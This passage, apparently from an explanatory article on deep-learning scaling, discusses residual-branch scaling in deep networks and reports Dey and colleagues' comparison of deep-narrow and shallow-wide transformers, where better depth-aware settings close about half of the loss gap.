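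The effect should be moderate for an image classifier of ordinary depth. With 54 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the non-linear part in the toy calculation is still about 7% of the linear part. Standard ResNets also use batch normalisation instead of either scale.

The work does cast doubt on some older comparisons of width and depth. If researchers choose the training settings on shallow networks and reuse them on deep ones, the deep networks start at a disadvantage. Dey and colleagues measured this disadvantage in transformers with about 1.5 billion weights outside the word tables. When the settings were adjusted for width only, a narrow model with 179 layers had a prediction loss of 2.386, against 2.302 for a wider model with 32 layers. With $\alpha = 1$ and matching settings, the losses were 2.330 and 2.286. Better scaling removed about half of the gap, but the wider model still had the lower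 loss.
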